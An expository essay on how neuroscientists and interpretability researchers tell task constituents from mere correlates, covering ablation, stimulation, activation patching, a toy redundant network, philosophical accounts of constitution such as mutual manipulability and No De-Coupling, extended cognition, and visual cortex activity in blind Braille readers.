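# Whether neural activity during a task is part of the task or only correlated with it

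## What it means for activity to be part of a task

Some parts of a brain or an artificial neural network become more active during a task. Neuroscientists measure this activity with electrodes and scanners, and people who study artificial networks can read every number inside them. These measurements show that the activity is correlated with the task, but not whether it is part of doing the task or only accompanies it. Philosophers have asked what that difference is, and experimenters have tried to settle particular cases by removing, silencing, stimulating or replacing the active part.

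The fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the brain, is a standard example. It becomes more active when people see faces, and in 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues linked its activity to face recognition. L'Hote (2022), in *Metaphysical Issues of Relevance to Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out three ways to explain the link: the activity might be identical to the recognition, constitute it (roughly as silver constitutes a coin), or cause it. L'Hote doubts that the two are strictly identical, because recognizing a face is essentially about faces, while the neural activity would be the same activity even if it were not about faces. But the correlation fits all three explanations, and L'Hote argues that data alone are not enough to choose among them, since the choice also depends on what identity, constitution and causation are.

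An experimenter needs a longer list. Call any part of a brain or network, together with what it does, a component. A brain area is one, and so is a single neuron, or an attention head (a unit in a language model that moves information from one word's position to another's). A component at work while someone recognizes a face could have any of these roles:

- A constituent. Its activity is part of the process by which this person recognizes the face. The fusiform area would be a constituent if, say, it matched the features in view against remembered faces.
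- An upstream cause. It supplies something to the process from outside. Signals from the retina bring about face recognition, but few people would say that the retina does any recognizing.
- A downstream effect. The recognition happens elsewhere and this component responds to the result, perhaps by starting a smile.
- An unused copy. It carries the same information as the components that do the work, but nothing that produces the answer draws on it.
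- A standing condition. The task needs it, but it does not change with the task. The supply of oxygen is one, and so is the brainstem activity that keeps a person awake.

A correlate is any component whose activity varies with the task, so everything on the list except the standing condition is a correlate. Downstream effects and unused copies are *mere* correlates, because they contribute nothing to the task. Biologists have lost years studying mere correlates. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, recall that researchers on the body's daily clock studied genes and proteins that rose and fell over the day but only reflected the clock's state, before Konopka and Benzer found the genes at the center of it. They also offer a way to identify a standing condition. A car needs gasoline, but it goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank, while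 it does go faster when the driver presses harder on the accelerator. Removing either one stops the car, so only increasing them shows the difference. No test this simple separates an upstream cause from a constituent, so philosophers have built formal theories of constitution.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

"The fusiform face area is part of face recognition" can be a claim about the system, meaning that activity there is part of how a particular person recognizes faces. It can also be a claim about the task, meaning that nothing could count as recognizing a face without such activity. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face would refute the claim about the task, if what the phone does counts as recognition.

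The claim about the system can be true while the claim about the task is false, because different mechanisms can perform the same task. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967, using pain as his example. Mammals, reptiles and mollusks all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share one physical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the simpler example of memory, which relies on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures called mushroom bodies in bees. David Lewis pointed out in 1969 that such variety doesn't rule out claims about particular systems. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery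 number is 61" seem inconsistent, but both can be true if the first is about this week and the second about last week. In the same way, hippocampal activity can be part of remembering in humans even though bees remember without a hippocampus.

Researchers can inspect artificial networks completely. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. Small changes to the settings or starting values led networks to learn different procedures from the same training examples. Some learned the Clock, an algorithm known from earlier work. Others learned a new one, which the researchers named the Pizza, and some ran several procedures in parallel. A component that does a step of the Clock could therefore be part of the task in one network and have no counterpart in another.

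It is debatable whether these are different ways of adding. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as realizations of a single algorithmic template. Both descriptions can be right, at different levels of detail. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised this problem for the whole debate about multiple realizability, arguing that its defenders tend to describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, and that much of the variety disappears when both are described at the same level of detail. Lawrence Shapiro argued similarly that a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one pull corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to the pulling. If two devices do differ in ways that matter to the job, then perhaps they belong to different kinds, with little in common beyond the "numbingly dull" fact that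 both remove corks. Similar doubts arise in real cases. When experimenters rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, the animals could see, but poorly, and their auditory cortex developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Critics therefore doubt both that the task was the same and that the mechanism was different.

The answer therefore depends on how we define the task. If we define it only by its inputs and outputs, the claim that the activity is part of the task will nearly always be false, since some other device could produce the same outputs without it. If the definition includes the procedure ("adding by the Clock algorithm"), the claim is trivially true. Laboratory tasks can be loosely defined too. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews experiments in which animals had to tell a rising sweep of sound from a falling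 one. Without auditory cortex, they did badly when both sweeps covered the same frequencies. They lost little when the frequencies only partly overlapped, because they could tell the sweeps apart by their first and last frequencies. Both experiments test "sweep discrimination", but an animal can succeed in the second without working out the sweep's direction.

Researchers who study consciousness have faced the same choice. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* agrees with the philosopher David Chalmers in rejecting the requirement that particular neurons be necessary for an experience. That requirement would rule out conscious machines, and silicon implants that preserve experience, before any evidence was available. It would also rule out two groups of neurons in one brain each being able to produce the same experience, which the claim about the system allows.

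### What each kind of experiment measures

Recording is a top-down experiment, in which the researcher starts the task and measures what a component does. A feature of the task is decodable if a trained classifier can recover it from the recorded activity, even if the system itself doesn't use that feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses certain requests. Activity in one layer may predict refusal even if that layer doesn't compute it, because something in earlier layers could cause both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* reports a further argument, by Colin Klein, about brain scans. An fMRI image shows the results of significance tests, and because the brain has so many causal connections, these tests are poor evidence about function,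 though they can identify areas worth studying further.

Removing or stimulating a component is a bottom-up experiment, in which the researcher changes the component and measures the effect on the task. A change made from outside is called an intervention, and removing or disabling a component is called an ablation. In brains, the oldest kind is the permanent lesion. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined a patient who had lost his speech, found a large lesion in the left frontal lobe at autopsy, and concluded that articulate speech was located there. In *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Bechtel uses an example from Richard Gregory to explain why this kind of inference is hard. A radio may hum when a transistor is removed, but that doesn't mean the transistor's function was to suppress hum. Barbara Von Eckardt Klein reconstructed the reasoning as an inference to the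 best explanation. It requires an account of the steps by which people normally speak, that losing one of those steps would produce the patient's symptoms, and that no better explanation is available.

Lesions also do damage beyond their target. They can cut nerve fibers that pass through it, and connected regions can degenerate. A drop in performance caused by such damage is an off-target effect. Compensation leads to the opposite error, because other components change what they do and restore performance. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* asks whether a region still counts as "necessary" if the symptoms last only until the surviving circuits adapt.

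Temporary silencing gives other brain areas less time to compensate than lasting damage does. Cooling works within minutes, and optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons, works within milliseconds. Slonina and colleagues conclude that rapid silencing shows which tasks an area is normally involved in, rather than which tasks strictly require it. Rapid silencing can still affect neurons outside the target area. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, optogenetic suppression of one patch of cortex produced mixed responses in neurons farther away.

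In stimulation experiments, researchers activate or perturb a component to see whether behavior follows or changes. In humans they often use magnetic pulses through the skull, and Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021) spell out the usual argument in *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*. If a process takes place in an area, stimulating the area will change performance; stimulating it did change performance; so the process takes place there. The conclusion does not follow, because the pulses may have reached a neighboring area, or altered a connected one that carries out the process. A null result is also inconclusive, because the pulses may have been too weak or the task too easy to reveal any impairment.

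Activation patching is available only in artificial networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity of one component. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces that component's activity with the saved activity, and checks how far the answer has moved from Rome toward Paris. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, whereas an ordinary ablation substitutes zeros or an average and so destroys everything the component carries, including the information that the sentence is in English.

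The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying activity from a corrupted prompt into a good run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the answer. Copying activity from a good run into a corrupted one, called denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. The replacement value can also change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that replacing activity with zeros and replacing it with resampled activity gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

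### Necessary and sufficient

Experimenters usually sum up such results with the words "necessary" and "sufficient". Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, objected that biologists misuse these terms of formal logic. Anderson and Sternberg replied that the words are shorthand for the outcomes of experiments. A gene is necessary for a process if the process fails without it, and sufficient if adding to the gene's activity makes the process occur in excess, or at an unusual time or place. Used this way, the terms are harmless, but claims that use them depend on the conditions of the experiment. Grace Lindsay's essay in The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, gives the example of a brainstem structure supposedly sufficient for the cries of mice. The cries also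 require vocal cords and lungs, and the circuits between brainstem and throat must be in the right state, which experimenters rarely measure.

Being necessary or sufficient for a task is different from being a constituent of it. Oxygen is necessary for face recognition, but it is a standing condition. Signals from the retina can be both necessary and sufficient, since nobody recognizes a face in view without them and the right pattern of them would trigger recognition, yet they are an upstream cause. A constituent can also be insufficient or unnecessary. Activating it alone produces nothing if it works only in combination with others, and removing it changes nothing if another component can also do the job. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, as an example of something sufficient but not necessary. Several studies had argued that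 memory retrieval does not need it, and researchers who planned their work on those studies alone could have missed that activating it can be enough to trigger retrieval.

### A toy network

A small network illustrates the problem with redundancy. Its task is to report its input, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Component C copies A but feeds into nothing. The output is always correct. A, B and C all match the input on every trial, so the input can be decoded perfectly from each, and we cannot tell them apart by recording their activity.

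Now set the input to 1 and ablate components by forcing them to 0.

| Forced to 0 | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A, B or C alone does not change the output. Ablating one component at a time therefore can't distinguish A, which feeds the output on every trial, from C, which is an unused copy. If B is removed first, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, while removing C still has no effect.

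Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the usual methods for studying artificial networks will systematically miss such causes. If A and B are each enough to produce an output, a test that counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it will count neither, although between them they produce the output.

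Stimulation works better here, because when the input is 0, forcing A to 1 turns the output to 1, while forcing C to 1 does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda analyze the same A-or-B circuit and conclude that denoising suits it better, since noising A or B alone has no effect. If the rule is A *and* B, noising works better because it finds both components, while denoising either one alone does nothing. Stimulation can also wrongly identify a component as part of the task. If another component, D, feeds the output but stays at 0 on every input, forcing D to 1 produces the output even though D does nothing during the task.

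*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved a related result about backups that stay dormant until a main component fails. Such a backup can match an irrelevant unit exactly in its activity, in how sensitive the output is to it, and in the effect of ablating it alone. The two differ in how much the ablation effect grows once the main component is removed. In the toy network, removing B increases the effect by 1 for A and 0 for C. The parallel is imperfect because A is active throughout, while a dormant backup contributes nothing when the network is intact.

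A more thorough remedy is to ablate every combination of components and calculate each component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in output when the component is restored, taken over every possible order of restoring the components one at a time. Whichever of A and B returns first brings back the output, so each scores one half, and C scores zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied the measure to a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Ablating a neuron labeled 0 by itself had little effect on the game score, but across combinations of ablations it ranked as the most influential neuron.

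Brains can behave in a similar way. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which silencing primary auditory cortex caused the full, severe trouble with locating sounds that researchers often attribute to its loss only when a neighboring area, the dorsal zone, was silenced too. Finding such pairs is laborious because the number of combinations doubles with each added component, from 8 for three components to more than a trillion for forty. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings instead of running them all, and even that is far more than anyone can do in a living animal.

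## Philosophical tests for telling a component from a correlate

Even ablating components in every combination cannot separate constituents from upstream causes and standing conditions, which make a difference to the output too. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for picking out the constituents, and most later proposals either repair his test or try to replace it. (Many of these philosophers use the word "component" only for constituents.)

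### Change in both directions

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) restates Craver's mutual manipulability test as three conditions. First, the component must be a physical part of the system that does the task. Second, some change to the component must change how the system does the task, which a bottom-up experiment can show. Third, some change to the task must change what the component does, which takes a top-down experiment to show.

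In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel gives the standard example of a mouse in a pool of cloudy water, searching for a platform hidden under the surface. The hippocampus passes the mutual manipulability test for being a component of the search because it is inside the mouse, damaging it makes the mouse worse at finding the platform, and its neurons change their firing as the mouse swims.

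The bottom-up condition is meant to rule out mere correlates, and Craver applied it to blood flow. More blood flows to a brain area when its neurons are active, and fMRI scanners detect this increase, which accompanies nearly every cognitive task. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's argument that preventing the increase would not prevent a person from doing the task, so the increase is not part of the mechanism. His argument is only about the increase. Cutting off the blood altogether would stop the task, but it would also stop almost everything else. Similarly, Craver said that people need a beating heart to complete a word from its first few letters, but the heartbeat is not part of how they do it.

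The blood-flow argument goes further than Craver's formal statement of the test. Under that statement, something is a constituent if it passes in both directions and is not one if it fails in both. Craver and colleagues insist that the test does not settle cases with one pass and one failure. Blood flow is one such case, because it changes with the task but (if Craver is right) the task does not change with it. Baumgartner and Casini point to several places in the book where a single failure is enough to exclude something. They conclude that Craver needed this stricter version because he wanted to judge explanations by whether they include all the constituents and nothing else.

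The stricter version excludes too much, though. Many nerve fibers have myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up their signals. Removing it slows or blocks the signals, but sending a signal doesn't change the myelin, at least over the seconds that most tasks take. The strict test therefore excludes myelin from the mechanism of fast signaling, although most physiologists would surely include it. The lenient test leaves undecided whether myelin is part of the mechanism.

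A candle in a sealed jar raises a different problem. Pumping out the oxygen puts out the flame, and lighting the candle uses up oxygen, so changing either one changes the other. The oxygen isn't part of the candle, but some of it is in the flame. Whether it is part of the burning or only something the burning needs depends entirely on the parthood condition, and no further manipulation will settle it. Neurons raise the same problem, since they use more oxygen when they work harder and fail without it.

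### The impossible intervention

A more damaging objection concerns what it means to change a task "from above". Craver took his idea of change from James Woodward's 2003 theory of causation, which relies on ideal interventions. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y affects Y only through X. For example, a way to test whether a falling barometer causes storms would be to push the needle down by hand. Lowering the air pressure would move the needle and bring on a storm by separate routes, so it wouldn't show whether the needle affects the storm.

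Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to find out about its parts. Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold up at a touch. Certain cells release potassium, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses, which folds the leaf. The argument goes like this:

1. To show that the potassium release is a constituent of the folding, the test requires an ideal intervention on the folding that changes the release. Its influence on the release must pass through the folding.
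2. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes. Philosophers say that the folding *supervenes* on what the cells do.
3. So anything that changes the folding, such as a touch, also changes at least one of the activities in the cells.
4. This could happen in three ways. The touch might change the folding, which then changes the cells. It might change the cells, which then cause the folding. Or it might affect the folding and the cells along separate paths.
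5. Wholes and their parts do not cause one another, so only the separate paths remain.
6. The touch therefore reaches the cells by a path that bypasses the folding, and so it is not an ideal intervention. The same is true of anything else that could make the leaf fold.

If the touch changed some other activity in the cells but not the potassium release, it might count as ideal with respect to the release. But it would not show that the release is a constituent, because the test requires the release to change.

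Given this argument, Craver's test on the strict reading implies that nothing is a constituent of anything. On the lenient reading it implies nothing false, but no component can ever pass it. The argument does not affect bottom-up experiments. A part can change without the whole changing, so a researcher can in principle intervene on the part and see what happens to the whole.

One way out is to deny step 5. Bert Leuridan accepted that constitution is a special kind of causation, which runs from part to whole and back. Few mechanists have followed him, partly because his view implies causal loops in which cause and effect are simultaneous. Woodward later loosened his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change whatever the whole supervenes on. This makes top-down interventions possible, but an experimenter would already have to know which parts the whole supervenes on, which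 is what the test was supposed to find out. Krickel raised this point in the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*.

Piccinini had written the post because he thought the objection must be wrong somewhere, given that scientists do these experiments all the time. He suggested that in a top-down experiment, scientists act on the *input* to the whole, which then affects the whole's constituents. Krickel's related idea was that the causal relations hold between a component and temporal parts of the task, such as its early stages. The most influential reply to the objection is similar.

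### Causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues agree that parts and wholes cannot cause each other. A neuron's electrical pulse doesn't cause its own rising phase, because the rising phase is part of the pulse. But they change the description of the experiments, representing a task as a process that begins with an input and ends with an output. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The touch comes before the activity of the worm's neurons and does not contain it, so researchers can perform an ordinary intervention on the touch.

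They then describe four conditions that together are enough to show that a neuron, say, is a constituent of this response:

- Inhibition: when an experimenter taps the worm's head while silencing the neuron, the worm doesn't back up, or backs up differently.
- Stimulation: when the experimenter excites the neuron directly, the worm backs up.
- Detection: when the experimenter taps the head and the worm backs up, the neuron is active.
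- Matching: the activity that the experimenter silenced or produced is of the same kind as the activity detected after a tap, and falls in an overlapping range.

Craver and colleagues call this the matched interlevel experiments criterion. The matching condition is needed because a neuron can be active in different ways in different experiments. Suppose that a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while the experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 pulses per second. The neuron was active both times, but nobody has shown that the bursts do anything. Or suppose that a light brush on the head makes a neuron fire faster, and that extreme stimulation makes it fire so fast that it dies. Both raise the firing rate, but brushing doesn't raise it enough to kill the neuron. Craver and colleagues concede that they have no general account of when two activities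 are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

A neuron that meets all four conditions lies causally between the touch and the retreat, meaning that the touch affects it and it helps to produce the retreat. Craver and colleagues also claim that being a constituent is nothing more than this causal betweenness, and that the experiments are evidence of it.

This test excludes unused copies and downstream effects, which do nothing to produce the output and so don't lie between it and the input. Upstream causes are harder to classify. The retina lies between input and output, and so is a constituent of face recognition, if the task begins when light enters the eye, but not if it begins when signals reach the cortex. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, observes that on this view people choose the input and output to suit their practical or explanatory interests.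 The line between a constituent and an upstream cause therefore depends partly on how people define the task, even when the claim is only about one system.

Kistler's main complaint is that causal betweenness does away with levels. The worm's retreat becomes a chain of firing neurons. But each neuron's firing is itself a process with an input and an output, so by the same reasoning it becomes a chain of events in the neuron's ion channels, and so on down. This ends in one long chain of events at the most basic level of physics, and "neuron" and "retreat" are just labels for shorter and longer stretches of it. Kistler doubts that there must be a most basic level, or that causation makes sense there if there is one. He also points out that biologists touch whole worms and record from whole neurons, which is a good reason to think both are real.

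Kistler's own proposal has two steps. Researchers first work out the causes and effects of each candidate separately, with tools suited to its size. They touch the head with something about its size, record from a neuron with an electrode, and watch the worm through a magnifying glass. Then they combine the results into one model and add a constitution relation for any candidate that lies causally between the touch and the retreat and is located inside the worm. By requiring that location, Kistler in effect restores the parthood condition, which Craver and colleagues had dropped as unnecessary.

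### Kidneys and bicycle brackets

Craver and colleagues offer their criterion only as a sufficient condition, and they give two examples of constituents that it misses. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone, so if a surgeon removes one, the concentration stays the same unless the body is under unusual strain. Each kidney therefore fails the inhibition experiment, as A and B did in the toy network, even though both kidneys were regulating the concentration before the surgery.

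The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the two pedals. Without it, pedaling doesn't move the bicycle. But no one can "stimulate" a bracket to make the bicycle move, and pedaling doesn't alter it. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism has stable parts like this. In the worm, for example, the structure of a neurotransmitter molecule stays the same whether or not anything touches the head. To find such constituents, researchers need other evidence, such as anatomy, the timing of events, or patterns of correlation.

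Baumgartner and Casini object that if a component can fail the experiments and still be a constituent, then failing them doesn't rule anything out, and Craver can no longer use his test to exclude blood flow. They also deny that the bracket is causally between the pedaling and the movement, because it would have to respond to the pedaling and it doesn't.

If Craver and colleagues widened their definition to include standing conditions like the bracket, it would also include gravity, mild weather and the friction of the road, which are standing conditions of cycling. The obvious way to include the bracket but not gravity is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle. This brings back the old parthood condition, which requires a whole, in this case the bicycle. The new theory had replaced such wholes with an input and an output.

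I expect most experimenters to care less about the bracket than about the opposite error, in which a component passes every experiment but contributes nothing to the task.

### A component that passes every experiment and contributes nothing

A causal path can run from input to output without the input affecting the output. Baumgartner and Casini borrow an example about the drug finasteride, which lowers testosterone. Testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can't push testosterone below that threshold, it never makes hair grow, even though each link in the chain is real. The matching condition seems to exclude such cases, because the testosterone levels in the two links don't overlap. Baumgartner and Casini therefore constructed a case that satisfies the matching condition but in which the input still doesn't affect the output.

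Their system has an input, an output, and two components in between, here called P and Q. Each is either 0 or 1. Q always copies the input. What P does and what the output responds to depend on which of three background conditions holds.

| Background | P | Output | Experiment that P passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | 1 only if P and Q are both 1 | Inhibition |
| 2 | Always 0 | Same as P | Stimulation |
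| 3 | Same as the input | Same as Q | Detection |

Suppose the inhibition experiment takes place in background 1, the stimulation experiment in background 2, and the detection experiment in background 3. In background 1, setting the input to 1 makes Q 1, P is 1 anyway, and the output is 1. Forcing P to 0 then turns the output to 0, so P passes. In background 2, forcing P to 1 turns the output to 1. In background 3, setting the input to 1 turns both P and the output to 1. P takes the same values throughout, so the matching condition holds.

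Yet P never passes anything on from the input to the output, because the input does not affect P in backgrounds 1 and 2, and P does not affect the output in background 3. In the previous section's terms, P is a standing condition in background 1 and an unused copy in background 3. In background 2 it resembles component D of the toy network, which could drive the output but never came on during the task. P plays a different role in each experiment, and it looks like a constituent only when the results are combined.

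Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test from the literature on causation. The experimenter keeps the background stable, holds Q at its previous value, and then changes the input. If P carried any influence, the output would sometimes change, but it never does in any of the three backgrounds. If the experimenter holds P fixed instead, the input still controls the output through Q in background 3, so Q is a constituent and P is not.

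The example is artificial, but a laboratory could easily make the same mistake by silencing an area in animals that are still learning a task, stimulating it under anesthesia, and recording from it in animals that have mastered the task. Running all the experiments in one background would be enough to reveal the mistake about P, because in each background P fails at least one of them. The test that Baumgartner and Casini recommend is more demanding, because the experimenter has to know about Q and be able to control it, and few neuroscientists know all the other routes through a brain.

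### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini have their own theory of constitution, which they first published in 2017 and call No De-Coupling. It turns the impossible intervention into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing its parts, then perhaps that is what makes them its parts. A component is a constituent of a task if it belongs to some set of components that meets four conditions:

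- Parthood: whatever the components in the set do takes place within the region of space and time that the task occupies.
- Coupling: every known cause of the task also causes a change in at least one component in the set, along a separate path.
- Minimality: no component can be dropped from the set without breaking the coupling.
- No de-coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes of the task researchers take into account.

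For the mimosa, this means trying touch, heat, electric shocks and anything else that folds the leaf, and looking for a stimulus that does so without changing the cells in question. If researchers keep failing to find one, they infer, as the best explanation, that the cells' activity is a constituent of the folding. A model containing only causes, in which each stimulus happens to affect both the leaf and the cells, could reproduce all the data, but it would not explain why no stimulus ever affects the leaf alone.

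On this theory, both kidneys are constituents. Each belongs to some set that meets the conditions, though perhaps not the same set, because a minimal set that contains one kidney may have to leave out the other. The theory excludes the bracket, provided that the bracket is a standing condition, because the causes that change the bicycle's movement then leave the bracket unchanged. The proviso is needed because a blow that cracked the bracket would change both the bracket and the bicycle's movement.

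Şerban and Holm argue in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* that No De-Coupling also fits laboratory practice better than mutual manipulability does. They examine research on long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons that may underlie learning. Researchers record from the hippocampus while animals learn, and block or saturate the strengthening to see how this affects memory.

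The theory also has weaknesses. Its proponents acknowledge that its verdicts are inductive, because however many causes of a task researchers have tried, the next might break the coupling. Excluding a component is no easier, because even if one set containing it can be decoupled from the task, it might belong to another set that can't. Researchers can exclude it only after a long and unsuccessful search for such a set. No De-Coupling defines the difference between constituents and everything else, but researchers can never finish applying it as the test Craver wanted.

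The account also relies heavily on the parthood condition, which has little support. Baumgartner and Casini say that one thing is part of another if the region of space and time it occupies is inside the other's, and like most writers on mechanisms they leave the harder questions about parts to metaphysicians. By this standard the extra blood in an active brain area is as much a part of the task as the neurons are. Researchers would have to use the other three conditions to exclude it, for example by finding something that changes performance but not blood flow. The definition suits artificial networks even less well. A program can spread one attention head across several chips and run many different heads on the same chip, so location is a poor guide to what is part of what.

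Piccinini objected to the separate paths. Someone who pushes a shopping cart also pushes the groceries in it. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* uses this example to challenge the idea that one causal path runs from the push to the loaded cart and another from the push to the groceries, since there was only one push. Krickel answered that in Woodward's framework a path runs between variables, so two variables make two paths. Baumgartner and Casini say much the same, and add that readers who dislike the term "common cause" can use another. This seems fair as a defense of their definition, but it makes the separateness of the paths a fact about how researchers describe the system, while Piccinini's objection was about the push itself.

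Jens Harbecke and Mark Couch adapt an idea that J. L. Mackie developed for causes, and their theories don't rely on interventions. A short circuit that causes a house fire isn't enough on its own, since the fire also needs oxygen and something flammable. But it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough, and other sets could also have started a fire. Similarly, a constituent is a necessary part of some set of activities that is enough for the task. Craver and colleagues find this appealing because it may help with redundancy, since the left kidney can belong to one sufficient set and the right kidney to another. The approach also allows different systems to do the same task with different parts.

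These accounts avoid the impossible-intervention objection, but regularities alone would never rule out the unused copy in the toy network without an intervention. Craver and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to combine the regularity accounts with intervention experiments.

### Coupled to a task or part of it

Philosophers have argued most about the difference between affecting a process and being part of it when debating extended cognition, the view that a person's thinking can include things outside the body. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, and that its contents are therefore among his beliefs.

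Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that this kind of argument confuses coupling with constitution. Otto's notebook reliably interacts with his thinking, but that does not show that the notebook is part of his thinking, just as the retina's influence on face recognition does not show that the retina recognizes faces. An argument for extended cognition has to show more than a causal connection, however close.

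Clark replied that coupling makes the notebook part of a larger system, and that this larger system remembers the address. The notebook doesn't have to think by itself, just as a single neuron doesn't. If he is right, Adams and Aizawa cannot dismiss the notebook merely because it has no mental life of its own. But they can still ask why we should say that the larger system remembers, rather than that Otto remembers little and looks things up in his notebook.

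Some philosophers have hoped that experiments could tell components from correlates. Baumgartner and Casini cite Alexander Gillett and colleagues, who in 2022 recommended that both sides use the matched experiments to find the boundaries of cognition. Baumgartner and Casini also cite Smart's argument that a wearable holographic display and its holograms are components of the human process of predicting protein structures.

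The notebook would probably pass. If a friend suggests the museum, Otto opens the notebook (detection). If someone has hidden it, he stays at home or gets lost (inhibition). If someone shows him the page with the address, he may well set off without a friend's suggestion (stimulation). The notebook lies causally between the suggestion and the trip, so it is a constituent of whatever process connects them.

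Adams and Aizawa have no reason to accept this result as decisive, because causal betweenness defines constitution as a position in a causal chain, and they deny that any such position is enough to make something part of thinking. Baumgartner and Casini add that the matched experiments are biased, since they can show that an object outside the body is a constituent but can never show that it isn't. Kistler requires constituents to lie inside the organism, which would exclude the notebook at once, but only by assuming what Adams and Aizawa set out to prove.

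Adams and Aizawa proposed a different criterion, arguing that genuine cognition involves representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone's conventions, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only because people use them that way. This is a claim about the task, since it implies that nothing without such representations could count as remembering. No experiment on Otto can test this claim, because both sides already agree about what would happen if he lost the notebook.

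## Visual cortex in blind Braille readers

In 1996, brain scans showed activity in the primary visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age while they read Braille. This seems surprising because Braille consists of raised dots that people read with their fingertips. Signals from the fingers reach the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, along a different pathway from the one that connects the eyes to the visual cortex in the occipital lobes, at the back of the head. Sadato (2005), in *How the Blind "See" Braille*, also notes that losing the primary visual cortex makes people blind but doesn't impair their touch.

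The activity depended on what the readers were doing. In the review *The Plastic Human Brain Cortex*, Pascual-Leone (2005) reports that it was weaker when blind people judged angles or widths by touch, and absent when they swept a finger over a uniform pattern of dots without having to respond. The activity could still have been only correlated with the task. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out that a visual cortex without visual input may become less inhibited, or may amplify weak signals from the other senses to keep its overall activity stable. Either change would make the area more active during touch, even if no other part of the brain used its output.

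### Disrupting the activity

In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted this activity with trains of magnetic pulses while people identified letters by touch. Participants who had been blind since early in life identified Braille or raised Roman letters, and sighted participants identified the raised Roman letters. The researchers aimed the pulses at the middle of the occipital lobes or at the sensorimotor area for the reading hand, and compared the results with "air" stimulation, in which the coil fires without stimulating the brain.

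Pulses to the occipital cortex doubled the errors blind participants made reading Braille. The pulses also made them worse at identifying the embossed letters, but didn't have this effect on sighted participants. According to Pascual-Leone, who took part in the study, the blind readers still knew they were touching Braille. They said the dots felt "flatter" or "less sharp", and some felt extra dots that weren't there.

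The sighted group makes it unlikely that the coil's clicking or the scalp twitching caused the errors. But the blind participants also had years of practice at reading with their fingers, which the sighted participants lacked. A follow-up study in 1999 addressed this by testing Braille readers who had gone blind after about the age of 14. Occipital pulses did not disrupt their reading, and scans showed no strong occipital activity while they read.

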